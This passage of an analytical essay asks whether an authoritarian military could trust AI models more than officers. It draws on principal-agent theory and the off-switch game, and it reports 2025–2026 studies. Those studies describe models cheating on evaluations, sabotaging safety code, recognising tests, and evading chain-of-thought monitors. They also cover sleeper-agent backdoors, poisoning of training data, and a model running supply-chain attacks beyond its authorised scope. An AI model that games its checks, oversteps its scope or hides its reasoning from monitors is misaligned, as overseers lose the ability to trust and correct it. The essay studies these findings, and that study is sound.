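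A machine is only partly like an officer, because an officer already has his own aims and a machine gets its aims from its makers. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a machine has no inherent conflict with its principal. Conflict arises because nobody can write a reward function that gives the right incentive in every situation. Punishment also works differently. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the law disciplines human agents by making them liable for misconduct, and warns against treating software as their equivalent.

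Much of the trouble with human agents comes from what the principal cannot see. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) cites the economists Laffont and Martimort's conclusion that if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that controls him perfectly, even when their aims conflict. Using machines could reduce the information problem, since software can log everything it does, but the principal must still know what he would want done in each case and be able to put it into the contract. A ruler may be unable to do that even if he can see every step his machine takes.

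### Orders that leave things out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. An ideal contract, called a complete contingent contract, would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short because drafters cannot foresee every circumstance, find it too expensive to write down the ones they do foresee, or know that no court could verify what happened. Reward functions have the same defects, and engineers may also not know how to express an aim in a form that a system can learn from. The paper concludes that errors in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

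They illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path after training, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function does not mention vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it, because she expects to pay for the damage or lose her job, and would be ashamed of breaking it. Courts, customs and her own conscience add unwritten terms to her contract.

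An army constantly relies on such terms. A captain ordered to clear a road for an armoured column by noon may find a Party elder's funeral procession on it. His orders do not mention funerals, but he stops the column because he can imagine what would happen to his career if he did not.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think penalties such as damages and dismissal would be hard to transfer to AI. They propose building systems that predict what a community would condemn and count it as a loss, much as a conscience does. This is a research programme, with no proof that it would succeed. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework.

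The robot in the example also had only its reward to go on. A current language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and would probably avoid the vase without being told. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still extends the argument to language models, because the range of possible outputs is too large for anyone to specify the right response to each. For a ruling party, the difficulty is greatest where its expectations are unwritten or recent. Most people have long agreed that vases shouldn't be broken, but a single purge can change whom an officer may safely offend, and the text a model learned from may still praise the official who was just purged.

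Leaders also leave gaps in their instructions on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons why people leave gaps in contracts, including that they plan to renegotiate once they know more and that they want to limit strategic behaviour by the other side. A leader who tells a theatre commander to "respond firmly" to a foreign patrol can later praise or disown him. If the leader gives the same order to a machine, either an engineer must decide beforehand what "firmly" means or the system will act on whatever meaning its training produced.

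The prospect of a later inquiry also restrains an officer. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models an agent whose calculation stops when its resources run out, although its principal may go on bearing losses. Suppose a drone has four minutes of battery left and its reward covers only what happens during the flight. A reckless strike near a border might raise its score, and the resulting diplomatic crisis would not lower it, because the crisis would begin the next morning. Engineers could add a penalty for strikes near borders, but only if they had thought of that case.

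### A readiness score

Even when a principal knows everything he wants, he may be able to measure only part of it. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that rewarding the part he can measure can draw effort away from the rest. In one of their models, a homeowner hires a builder and can observe whether he finishes on time but not how carefully he works. The house is worthless to her without careful work, and the builder finds an hour of either kind of effort equally burdensome. The best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, even if the builder does not mind financial risk, because a bonus would lead him to put all his effort into finishing quickly.

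The fixed sum works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because they assume that the builder will do some work without a bonus and will divide that work as the homeowner asks. It would not work for a system that learns only from its reward, because training cannot favour one behaviour over another if they all earn the same reward. A language model may have acceptable habits from its earlier training on text, but the ruler would be relying on habits he did not choose.

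Suppose an agent, human or machine, manages ten hours of a brigade's time. An hour of real training adds 1 point to the brigade's readiness score and 1 to its true readiness. An hour of polishing reports adds 2 points to the score and nothing to true readiness. If the brigade spends *h* hours polishing reports and the rest training, the score is 10 + *h* and true readiness is 10 − *h*. An agent that maximises the score spends all ten hours on reports, which gives a score of 20 and a true readiness of zero.

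People also game the measures used to judge them. The PLA has had to warn its officers against it, and Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI, where the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent. Trained systems have gamed their measures in practice, as when a program for a boat-racing game circled for points and never finished the race.

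Now add audits. Suppose an auditor examines each polished hour with probability *q*, and an hour that he catches scores −2 instead of +2. On average, an hour of polishing then earns

2(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 2 − 4*q*

Real training earns 1 point, so it is the better choice only when *q* exceeds 0.25. If the auditor only cancelled the 2 points, *q* would have to exceed 0.5. The agent still spends all ten hours polishing if the auditor checks 24% of polished hours, but none if the auditor checks 26%, so a ruler who pays for slightly too few audits gets no extra readiness.

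He must also find auditors. If he draws them from the officer corps he distrusts and 40% of them cover up what they find, he has to raise the audit rate from 25% to about 42% to have the same effect. If more than three-quarters cover up, even an audit of every hour is not enough.

The ruler can make the penalty enormous because a program, unlike a person, does not resent it or plot to escape it. If a polished hour that an auditor catches scores −98, honest audits of slightly more than 1% of such hours are enough, so the penalty works even if many auditors are corrupt. But if an auditor falsely reports 2% of the honest training hours as polished, each hour of real training loses about one point on average, and the system may learn to do nothing.

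Training can also teach a system when to expect an audit. Suppose that in half the weeks headquarters announces an inspection and auditors catch 60% of the hours spent polishing reports, and in the other weeks nobody checks. The average rate is 30%, which is above the threshold, but a system scores highest by training the brigade in inspection weeks and polishing reports in the others. Once that system is in service and the announcements stop, it polishes reports all the time. Unless training continues in the field, polishing a report there brings no penalty, so the system's conduct depends on what it learned in training.

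A ruler could instead take away the opportunity to cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that limits on what an agent may do can substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure. If the program that schedules training cannot write to the reporting system, it cannot embellish reports. Such a limit may well work better on software than on a commander, who can get around it by calling a friend on the staff. But if the score does not account for difficulty, the program could still raise it by scheduling easy exercises.

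### Pursuing an incomplete goal to its limit

The readiness example has one particular score and one particular way to cheat. A more general result comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, who ask when optimising an incomplete goal must eventually harm the principal. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The principal values a number of attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
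- The goal he gives the machine mentions only some of these attributes.
- Resources are limited, so the machine cannot keep raising one attribute without eventually lowering another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes the result either impossible or worse than any level the principal cares to name. Mathematicians express this as a condition called compactness.
- At least one attribute that the goal omits can fall very low.
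- The machine keeps going until its score is as high as it can get.

Under these conditions the principal ends up worse off than when he started, and his loss can be arbitrarily large if the neglected attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever optimisation method the machine uses and whichever attributes the principal mentioned.

In a small example of the same kind, a leader has ten units of effort to divide between destroying enemy radars, *x*, and keeping a port undamaged so that his own ships can use it, *y*. He needs both, so the value to him is *x* times *y*. His forces begin with *x* at 2 and *y* at 8, a value of 16. He tells the machine to destroy radars and does not mention the port, so the machine's score keeps rising as it shifts effort from the port to the radars. The value to the leader rises to 25 when *x* reaches 5, then falls back to 16 when *x* is 8 and to about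 1 when *x* is 9.9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a simulated content recommendation system whose designer valued four attributes but put only two of them in the goal. The value to the designer rose at first, then fell, and eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two attributes were in the goal.

The theorem describes where the process ends but not how long it takes. An officer chasing a score may stop while *x* is still near 5 because he gets tired, runs out of time or moves to another post. A weak program may also stop there. A better optimiser with the same incomplete goal is more dangerous, so a ruler cannot assume that each new generation of machines will serve him better than the last.

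The same paper offers two remedies. One is to make the machine leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so any gain in the score is also a gain for the principal. But the principal then has to protect many things he has not listed, and weapons in war are supposed to change their surroundings. The other is to update the goal often. At each step the principal tells the machine to work on the attributes he cares about most at that moment, and he changes the instruction before losses in other attributes outweigh the gains. This is certain to help only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how fast the principal can react.

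Armies buy automation largely for speed. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that the usual ways of monitoring an agent may fail when AI acts at unprecedented speed and scale. A leader could revise a logistics program's goals every evening, but if a drone swarm finishes its attack in six minutes, he will probably revise its goal only after the attack.

### The off-switch game

Frequent correction also requires a machine that accepts correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and their colleagues studied this with a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot has found an action worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

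The robot aims to maximise value for the human but is uncertain about *U*, the value of its proposed action to the human. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to a strike being worth 10 to the leader and 0.3 to its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the robot waits, a leader who always judges correctly allows the strike when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

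If the robot is certain that the strike is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting for the leader, and if there is even a small chance that he will wrongly stop the strike, it does better to bypass him. The robot does this to serve him, without any desire to survive or rule.

Leaders do make mistakes. Suppose, to simplify the paper's model, that the leader has the same probability *e* of making the wrong choice about a good strike as about a bad one. Waiting is then worth 7 − 13*e*, and the uncertain robot still defers as long as *e* is below about 46%. If the robot's probability that the strike is good rises from 0.7 to 0.99, it defers only when *e* is below about 2%. Not deferring is reasonable in some cases. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. A designer therefore has to make a robot uncertain enough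 to be correctable but confident enough to be useful.

Later papers extend the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will choose for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and calls the original paper's statistical assumptions typically unrealistic. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a less than fully rational human will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty may not be enough. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the original game as a special case. In its model, the system defers because of the rewards it learns, without built-in uncertainty about the human's aims.

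*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a more hopeful argument. Some earlier researchers tried to make machines indifferent to shutdown, so that they would neither resist nor seek it. The paper argues that an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent once a person has asked it to shut down. Many such agents would prefer the request to succeed, because ignoring it risks a worse outcome. This argument holds only if the machine already cares about those preferences, which is much of what a buyer would need to establish.

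The game has only one human, so the person pressing the switch is always the person the robot serves, which is why the press is informative. A ruler who fears a coup cannot assume this. If plotters switch off the drones that guard him, this affects the robot's calculation as if he had pressed the switch by mistake. A robot that makes no allowance for plotters will let them disarm the ruler, while one that makes a large allowance may carry on when he himself tells it to stop.

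### When an order is a mistake

The off-switch game covers only the instruction to stop. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers orders in general. In its model, a human who knows her own preferences orders a robot to take some action at each step, and the robot decides whether to comply. The robot shares her goal but has to learn what it is from her orders, some of which do not serve that goal.

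Blind obedience is the best policy for a robot only if the human giving the orders is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that correctly infers her preferences from all her orders so far and acts on them serves her better than one that carries out each order literally. For example, a leader might mistakenly order artillery to fire on grid square 4417, where his own troops are, instead of 4471, where the enemy is. An obedient battery would shell his troops, while one that had learned from his earlier orders how much he values them could aim at the right square or query the order.

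This gain requires some disobedience, since a robot that never disobeys cannot do better than its orders. In the long run, the ideal robot in this model follows an order only when the order is the best available action. A leader who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from such a robot, but his orders are also poorer evidence of what he wants, so the robot takes longer to learn it.

The results so far assume that the robot's model of human preferences is incomplete but basically sound. Milli and colleagues also simulated a robot whose model left out some features the human cared about. It disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse for her than a blindly obedient robot. When the model instead included extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be but still outperformed a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues warn that the advantage of autonomy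 can easily become a loss.

This might happen to a party leader. Suppose a machine's model of his preferences covers only territory, casualties, ammunition and time. A week before a Party congress, he orders a fleet to turn back from an operation that is going well, because he wants no surprises while he settles a dispute over appointments. No version of the machine's model makes this order the best choice. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this type never follows such an order, so the fleet would continue the operation. Political motives like this are also the ones a leader is least likely to explain to his engineers.

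One proposed safeguard is for the robot to obey every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in simulations, while it checks how often its model can make sense of them. If the model often fails, the robot stays obedient. A military could run such trials in peacetime exercises. But exercises would reveal a feature missing from the model only if it affected the leader's orders in them, and a leader may not know how he will weigh his own survival against a defeat until he has to choose.

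An agent can differ from its principal in beliefs as well as goals. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) examines the case where they disagree about how the world works. A principal who ignores the difference may offer a contract that serves him badly or that the agent rejects. The paper proposes learning the agent's beliefs by offering contracts that reveal them, and assumes that the principal knows how the world really works. But a leader whose subordinates falsify their reports may have wrong beliefs himself.

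Milli and colleagues advise making machines lean towards obedience for now, and aiming in the long run for machines that can judge when to follow orders. A ruling party might welcome the first recommendation, but a machine that judges when to follow orders could refuse them, as a human officer can.

### Literal execution or discretion

A machine that executes orders literally will fail where they are incomplete. If it instead fills the gaps by inferring what the leader meant, it has some of the discretion that made him distrust his officers. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) argues that successful delegation needs both enough alignment and enough discretion, an observation it traces to the sociologist Max Weber. The Party has to give officers discretion without being sure they are aligned with it. It can withhold discretion more completely from machines than from people, but then it must write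 much better orders.

A machine with discretion to depart from orders may misunderstand the leader, but unlike a general, it has no faction to help. Engineers can later rerun a decision with one fact changed and see whether the result changes. But when an automated battery does not fire during a crisis, the leader has minutes to work out whether it understood his wishes, misunderstood them or came under someone else's control.

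One compromise is a machine that asks before it acts, as Party organisations in the military already must. Asking is often the best move in the off-switch game, but that game involves only one decision. Suppose two hundred automated units each send three questions an hour to a leader who needs a minute to answer each one. He can answer only sixty of the six hundred questions that arrive each hour. If staff officers answer the rest, much of the discretion returns to the people he wanted to replace, and if another machine answers them, he needs to know how well that machine understands him.

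A machine may seek human input and still be badly aligned. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a willingness to seek input might one day serve as a signal of alignment, because a badly aligned system loses more from being corrected. They add that a system could exploit this by asking only about matters on which it expects to agree with the human.

They also draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is the ability to get one's choice implemented, which depends largely on who has the information. The chairman responsibility system gives Xi a great deal of formal authority. But if a machine has the sensor data and he has thirty seconds to approve its plan, the real authority lies mostly with the machine, or with whoever trained it.

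### Tasks narrow enough to specify

A defender of the substitution thesis can answer that this argument proves too much, since armies already use many automatic devices without first writing down everything their leaders value. If a task is narrow, a short instruction may cover nearly everything that matters, and the theorems allow for this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result does not apply if the machine leaves everything outside its goal alone, or if it stops early enough. In their work on job design, Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one agent and the rest to another.

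The conditions in these papers suggest that, for a suitable military task, the score should cover almost everything the leader wants, the machine should have little effect on anything else, and someone who did not carry out the task should be able to check the result. None of the papers lists such tasks.

Predicting engine failures from vibration fits well because the prediction changes nothing by itself and a mechanic can open the engine to check. Counting ships in satellite photographs fits for similar reasons, as does searching for mines on a stretch of seabed, since a second vehicle can repeat the search. Shooting down missiles that are about to hit a warship fits when the ship is alone at sea, because the aim is simple, the engagement lasts seconds and everyone can see whether it worked. Near an airport, the same system has to distinguish missiles from airliners, so its instructions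 have to cover far more.

Moving fuel and ammunition is a harder case. A program that minimises delivery times may run down a commander's emergency reserves, but he can set a minimum level and check the reserves each evening.

Enforcing a blockade of Taiwan would not fit. Someone has to decide how much force to use against a ship that ignores a warning, and whether that changes if the ship carries medicine or flies the flag of a nuclear power. The leader may not have decided this himself, and may prefer to wait until he has to. Controlling a crowd, committing the last reserves and deciding which of two rival leaders has the right to give orders are unsuitable for the same reason.

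Machines could therefore take over much useful military work. But if a ruler divides that work as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, officers keep the tasks whose results are hard to measure, including most of the decisions in which a disloyal officer could seriously harm the ruler. He would know much more accurately how many of a brigade's vehicles will start, but he would still depend on its commander to send them where he wanted.

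## Laboratory tests of whether trained models do as they are told

The formal results mostly assume that a machine pursues the goal its designers wrote down, even if they wrote it badly, but training does not guarantee this. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside testers published many experiments on what models had learned. Nearly all of these experiments use large language models, which first learn from huge amounts of text and are then trained to carry out tasks.

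A ruler who wanted to give such a model an officer's work would need to know whether training had given it the aim he asked for, whether his testers could tell if it had not, and whether the model would stay within the authority he gave it.

### What a reward selects

Each time a model in training attempts a task and receives a score, the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it. In its simplest form the adjustment is

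change in θ = α × *R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here θ is the model's internal numbers, *R* is the reward, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*. The symbol ∇ gives the direction to move θ that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. The formula includes the situation, the action and the reward, but not the model's reason for taking the action.

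Suppose an army trains a model on ten thousand simulated exercises, and Xi's headquarters holds the valid codes in all of them. A model that has learned to obey Xi will earn the same rewards as one that has learned to obey whoever has the codes. Trainers can distinguish the two by adding exercises in which a rebel steals the codes. They would then have to think of cases in which Xi gives orders at gunpoint, or two headquarters both claim to speak for him. Staff at a defence institute would also have to get permission to write a few thousand scripts in which a coup against Xi succeeds.

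Promotion boards have a similar problem with officers, because they also reward conduct and guess at motives, but they can at least look into an officer's past.

### Eleven hours or 270

The difference between good conduct and a good score shows when a model finds a way to get the score without doing the task. METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, found this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than a hundred coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimates the length of task the model can complete half the time.

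METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also estimated the length of task that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

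The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model gets ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails at three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard the four tasks on which it cheated. A contractor selling the model to an army would clearly prefer to report 70%.

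METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust, and notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It also discloses that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, but says it changed no conclusions in response to OpenAI's review.

Other models do this too. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without leaving a defined area or breaking stated rules. AISI reported that every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, as The Decoder reported from AISI's chart. These are minimum figures,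 because AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts and it may have missed some cases.

More capable models did not cheat more often than weaker ones. AISI concludes that the details of training strongly influence how often a model cheats, which is moderately good news for a buyer because engineers can change training. It adds that a more capable model could still do more damage at the same rate of cheating, and gives military decision-making as an example of a field where unintended actions may be very harmful.

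### When cheating spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an experiment called *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. It gives some reason to think that cheating may spread beyond coding tests, which would make it matter more to a general staff.

Anthropic's researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where they knew those tricks would work. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in about 12% of runs, although it had never been rewarded for sabotage. Ordinary safety training then made it behave better in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent, carrying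 out a series of steps with software tools.

The same researchers found that a simple change to the training instructions reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, the model still cheated but misbehaved far less in other ways. Their explanation is that a model trained on human writing has learned to associate breaking rules with being malicious in general, and that the changed instructions break this association.

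The researchers made the effect more likely by supplying the tricks and choosing tasks where they would work, so the 12% does not estimate how often a model in normal use would sabotage anything. But an army would have trouble preventing the first step, in which a model learns to cheat on its score. The readiness score in the previous section rewarded polished reports, and a model that learned from it to falsify reports might also learn other misconduct, including sabotage, whereas an officer who exaggerates how many vehicles are working does not usually go on to sabotage equipment.

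### Recognising a test

A ruler could accept some doubt about what training had produced if his testers could reliably check the trained model. One way to check is to rerun a decision with one fact changed.

One of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5, attacked real systems during an exercise that a set-up mistake had left connected to the internet. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic then restarted the model from chosen points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking at much the same rate, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also gave other copies of the model single pieces of the same evidence without the preceding events, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems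 were real. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

These tests established more about what would have changed the model's conduct than an inquiry could ever establish about a human officer's. But Anthropic could run them because it already had the record of a failure. It concedes that its checks before release had not warned it of misconduct this serious, and that it had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

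Tests before release have a weakness that researchers call evaluation awareness. A model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, and OpenAI looked for this in models' written reasoning in work published in September 2025. In one experimental run, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The models misbehaved less when the researchers added such remarks to the reasoning and more when they removed them.

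So a model can pass a test because it recognises it, and Anthropic's later experiments show that it can also fail for that reason. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 episode, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time, always after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for the real world.

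Being able to test loyalty with a faked coup is one reason a distrustful ruler might prefer machines, but the test is unreliable if the model can detect it. The model may refuse the rebel's order because it has detected a loyalty test, or accept it because it has detected a game in which nothing is at stake. The ruler could make the exercise more realistic by using real channels, real names and a convincing rebel, but a ruler who fears a coup would not want his engineers to practise one.

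### Reading the reasoning

Testers would depend less on staged scenarios if they could see why a model acts as it does. The easiest place to look is its chain of thought, the text many models write as they work through a problem. People can usually read it, and a second model can search it for signs of trouble.

A model's written reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence of cheating. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often described it as allowed.

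OpenAI found that the chain of thought had become a weaker source of evidence in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and could sometimes get past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. However, an army's enemies would have reason to give its models the same instruction to evade monitoring.

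The design of future models may make the problem worse. Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same network layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were more concerned about the precedent than about Astra itself. If other companies copy the method and take it further, models' reasoning steps could become completely unreadable to people.

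The alternative is interpretability, which means studying the numbers inside the model. As a model reads or writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for two kinds of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and look for a weighted sum that is high for one kind and low for the other. They can then calculate this sum, called a probe, while the model works on something new. A probe can be very accurate if the researchers know what they are looking for and have good examples of it. However, it does not give a general account of the model's goals, and it may respond to some other feature that happened to accompany dishonesty in the examples.

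In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic had full access to the model and strong reasons to look, but its interpretability evidence only "weakly" suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. Few courts-martial would convict on such evidence, although the Chinese military has disciplined people with less published evidence.

Monitoring models' actions is more reliable than monitoring their written reasoning. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour from these episodes. Monitors that relied on the models' written reasoning caught the other cases but would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the claim that the environment was simulated.

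The number of people needed to monitor an army's models depends heavily on the false alarm rate. Suppose the models take a million actions a day, of which 100 are out of bounds. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, the army needs 42 people on eight-hour shifts. A ruler might much prefer this to watching an officer corps, provided the 42 are honest and nobody needs an answer in less than two minutes.

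### Planted behaviour

So far the misconduct has been accidental, but a ruler who fears plots also has to consider backdoors.

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived the usual methods of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Showing a model examples of its bad behaviour and training it to stop could even teach it to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well everywhere else. A ruler who used such training to remove disloyalty from a military AI could therefore end up with a system that behaves better in tests but is still disloyal when triggered.

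Later work suggests that planting a behaviour is easier than researchers had assumed. In October 2025 AISI reported on a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in which experimenters added poisoned documents to models' training text. About 250 documents were enough, and the number hardly changed between a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion. Many people had thought an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would be harder as the text grew. The planted behaviour was trivial, as the trigger only made the model produce gibberish, and it is unknown whether so few documents could teach a model to accept a different commander.

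Tests of detection methods have had mixed results. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers showed that simple probes could predict almost perfectly when that paper's backdoored models were about to misbehave. They warned that a backdoor planted for an experiment might be easier to detect than one that arose naturally or that somebody had tried to hide. In a 2025 exercise that tested ten detection methods, AISI had one team train some models to underperform deliberately and another team try to identify them. The second team could not identify them reliably. Further training on correct examples restored the models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

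A ruler has one advantage over the investigators in these experiments, because he can own the whole process and have several teams independently check the data and the training before anyone builds the model. This makes a lone saboteur's job much harder, but it also multiplies the number of people who know exactly how the checks work.

### Staying within bounds

Much of a ruler's anxiety is about whether officers will stay within the limits of their authority. AISI has tested whether models stay within such limits more directly than anyone else. In September 2026 it published simulations in which a model worked on a security test with a defined scope and could reach other, simulated targets that nobody had asked it to attack. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker corrupts software that the victim will later install.

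According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created false identities and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the model to a list of local systems, but Astra still sometimes completed attacks on simulated targets on the internet.

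Some features of the tests raised the numbers. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity in the released product. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI had also first given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the permitted routes already appeared to be exhausted. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since the model may have noticed that its targets were not real.

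Astra often asked for permission, which neither of the older models ever did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This may be the most useful detail for a military reader, because the last section's overworked leader, who gets six hundred questions an hour and has time for sixty, would be strongly tempted to set up the same kind of reply.

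OpenAI, by contrast, reports from its own tests that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. These results and the contrary ones could easily both be true. Suppose an older model oversteps in 1% of ordinary tasks and 6.3% of high-pressure ones, and a newer model in 0.5% of ordinary tasks and 29.2% of high-pressure ones. If one task in a thousand is high-pressure, the newer model oversteps about half as often overall. An office would be right to prefer the newer model, but a ruler buying for the high-pressure cases might well prefer the older one.

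In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This supports the defenders of testing, since the company found the fault before the public did and gave up a launch because of it. It is also evidence that a developer with great resources and strong commercial reasons to produce a controllable model can fail to do so, even a few weeks after describing the model's predecessor as its best aligned.

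A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale about two weeks before AISI published new tests of it on 1 December, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The tests measured its skill at attacking, not its restraint. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, if two models overstep their authority equally often, one that can do this could cause far more trouble than one that can't.

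### Training that reduces misconduct

Developers have reduced several of these faults, some of them greatly, so it would be wrong to treat the faults as fixed properties of machines.

In the joint study of September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as lying to the user, secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. The rate fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

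Some of the fall may have happened because o3 became better at recognising tests. If it had recognised a fifth of the tests, behaved perfectly in those and acted as before in the rest, its rate would have fallen only to about 10%, so recognition at that level cannot explain most of the improvement. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and nobody knows how often this happens.

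In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a more systematic attempt. They gave AI agents the job of finding training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and obedience to instructions smuggled into data. The agents proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again, for up to two days. For each test the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

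(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

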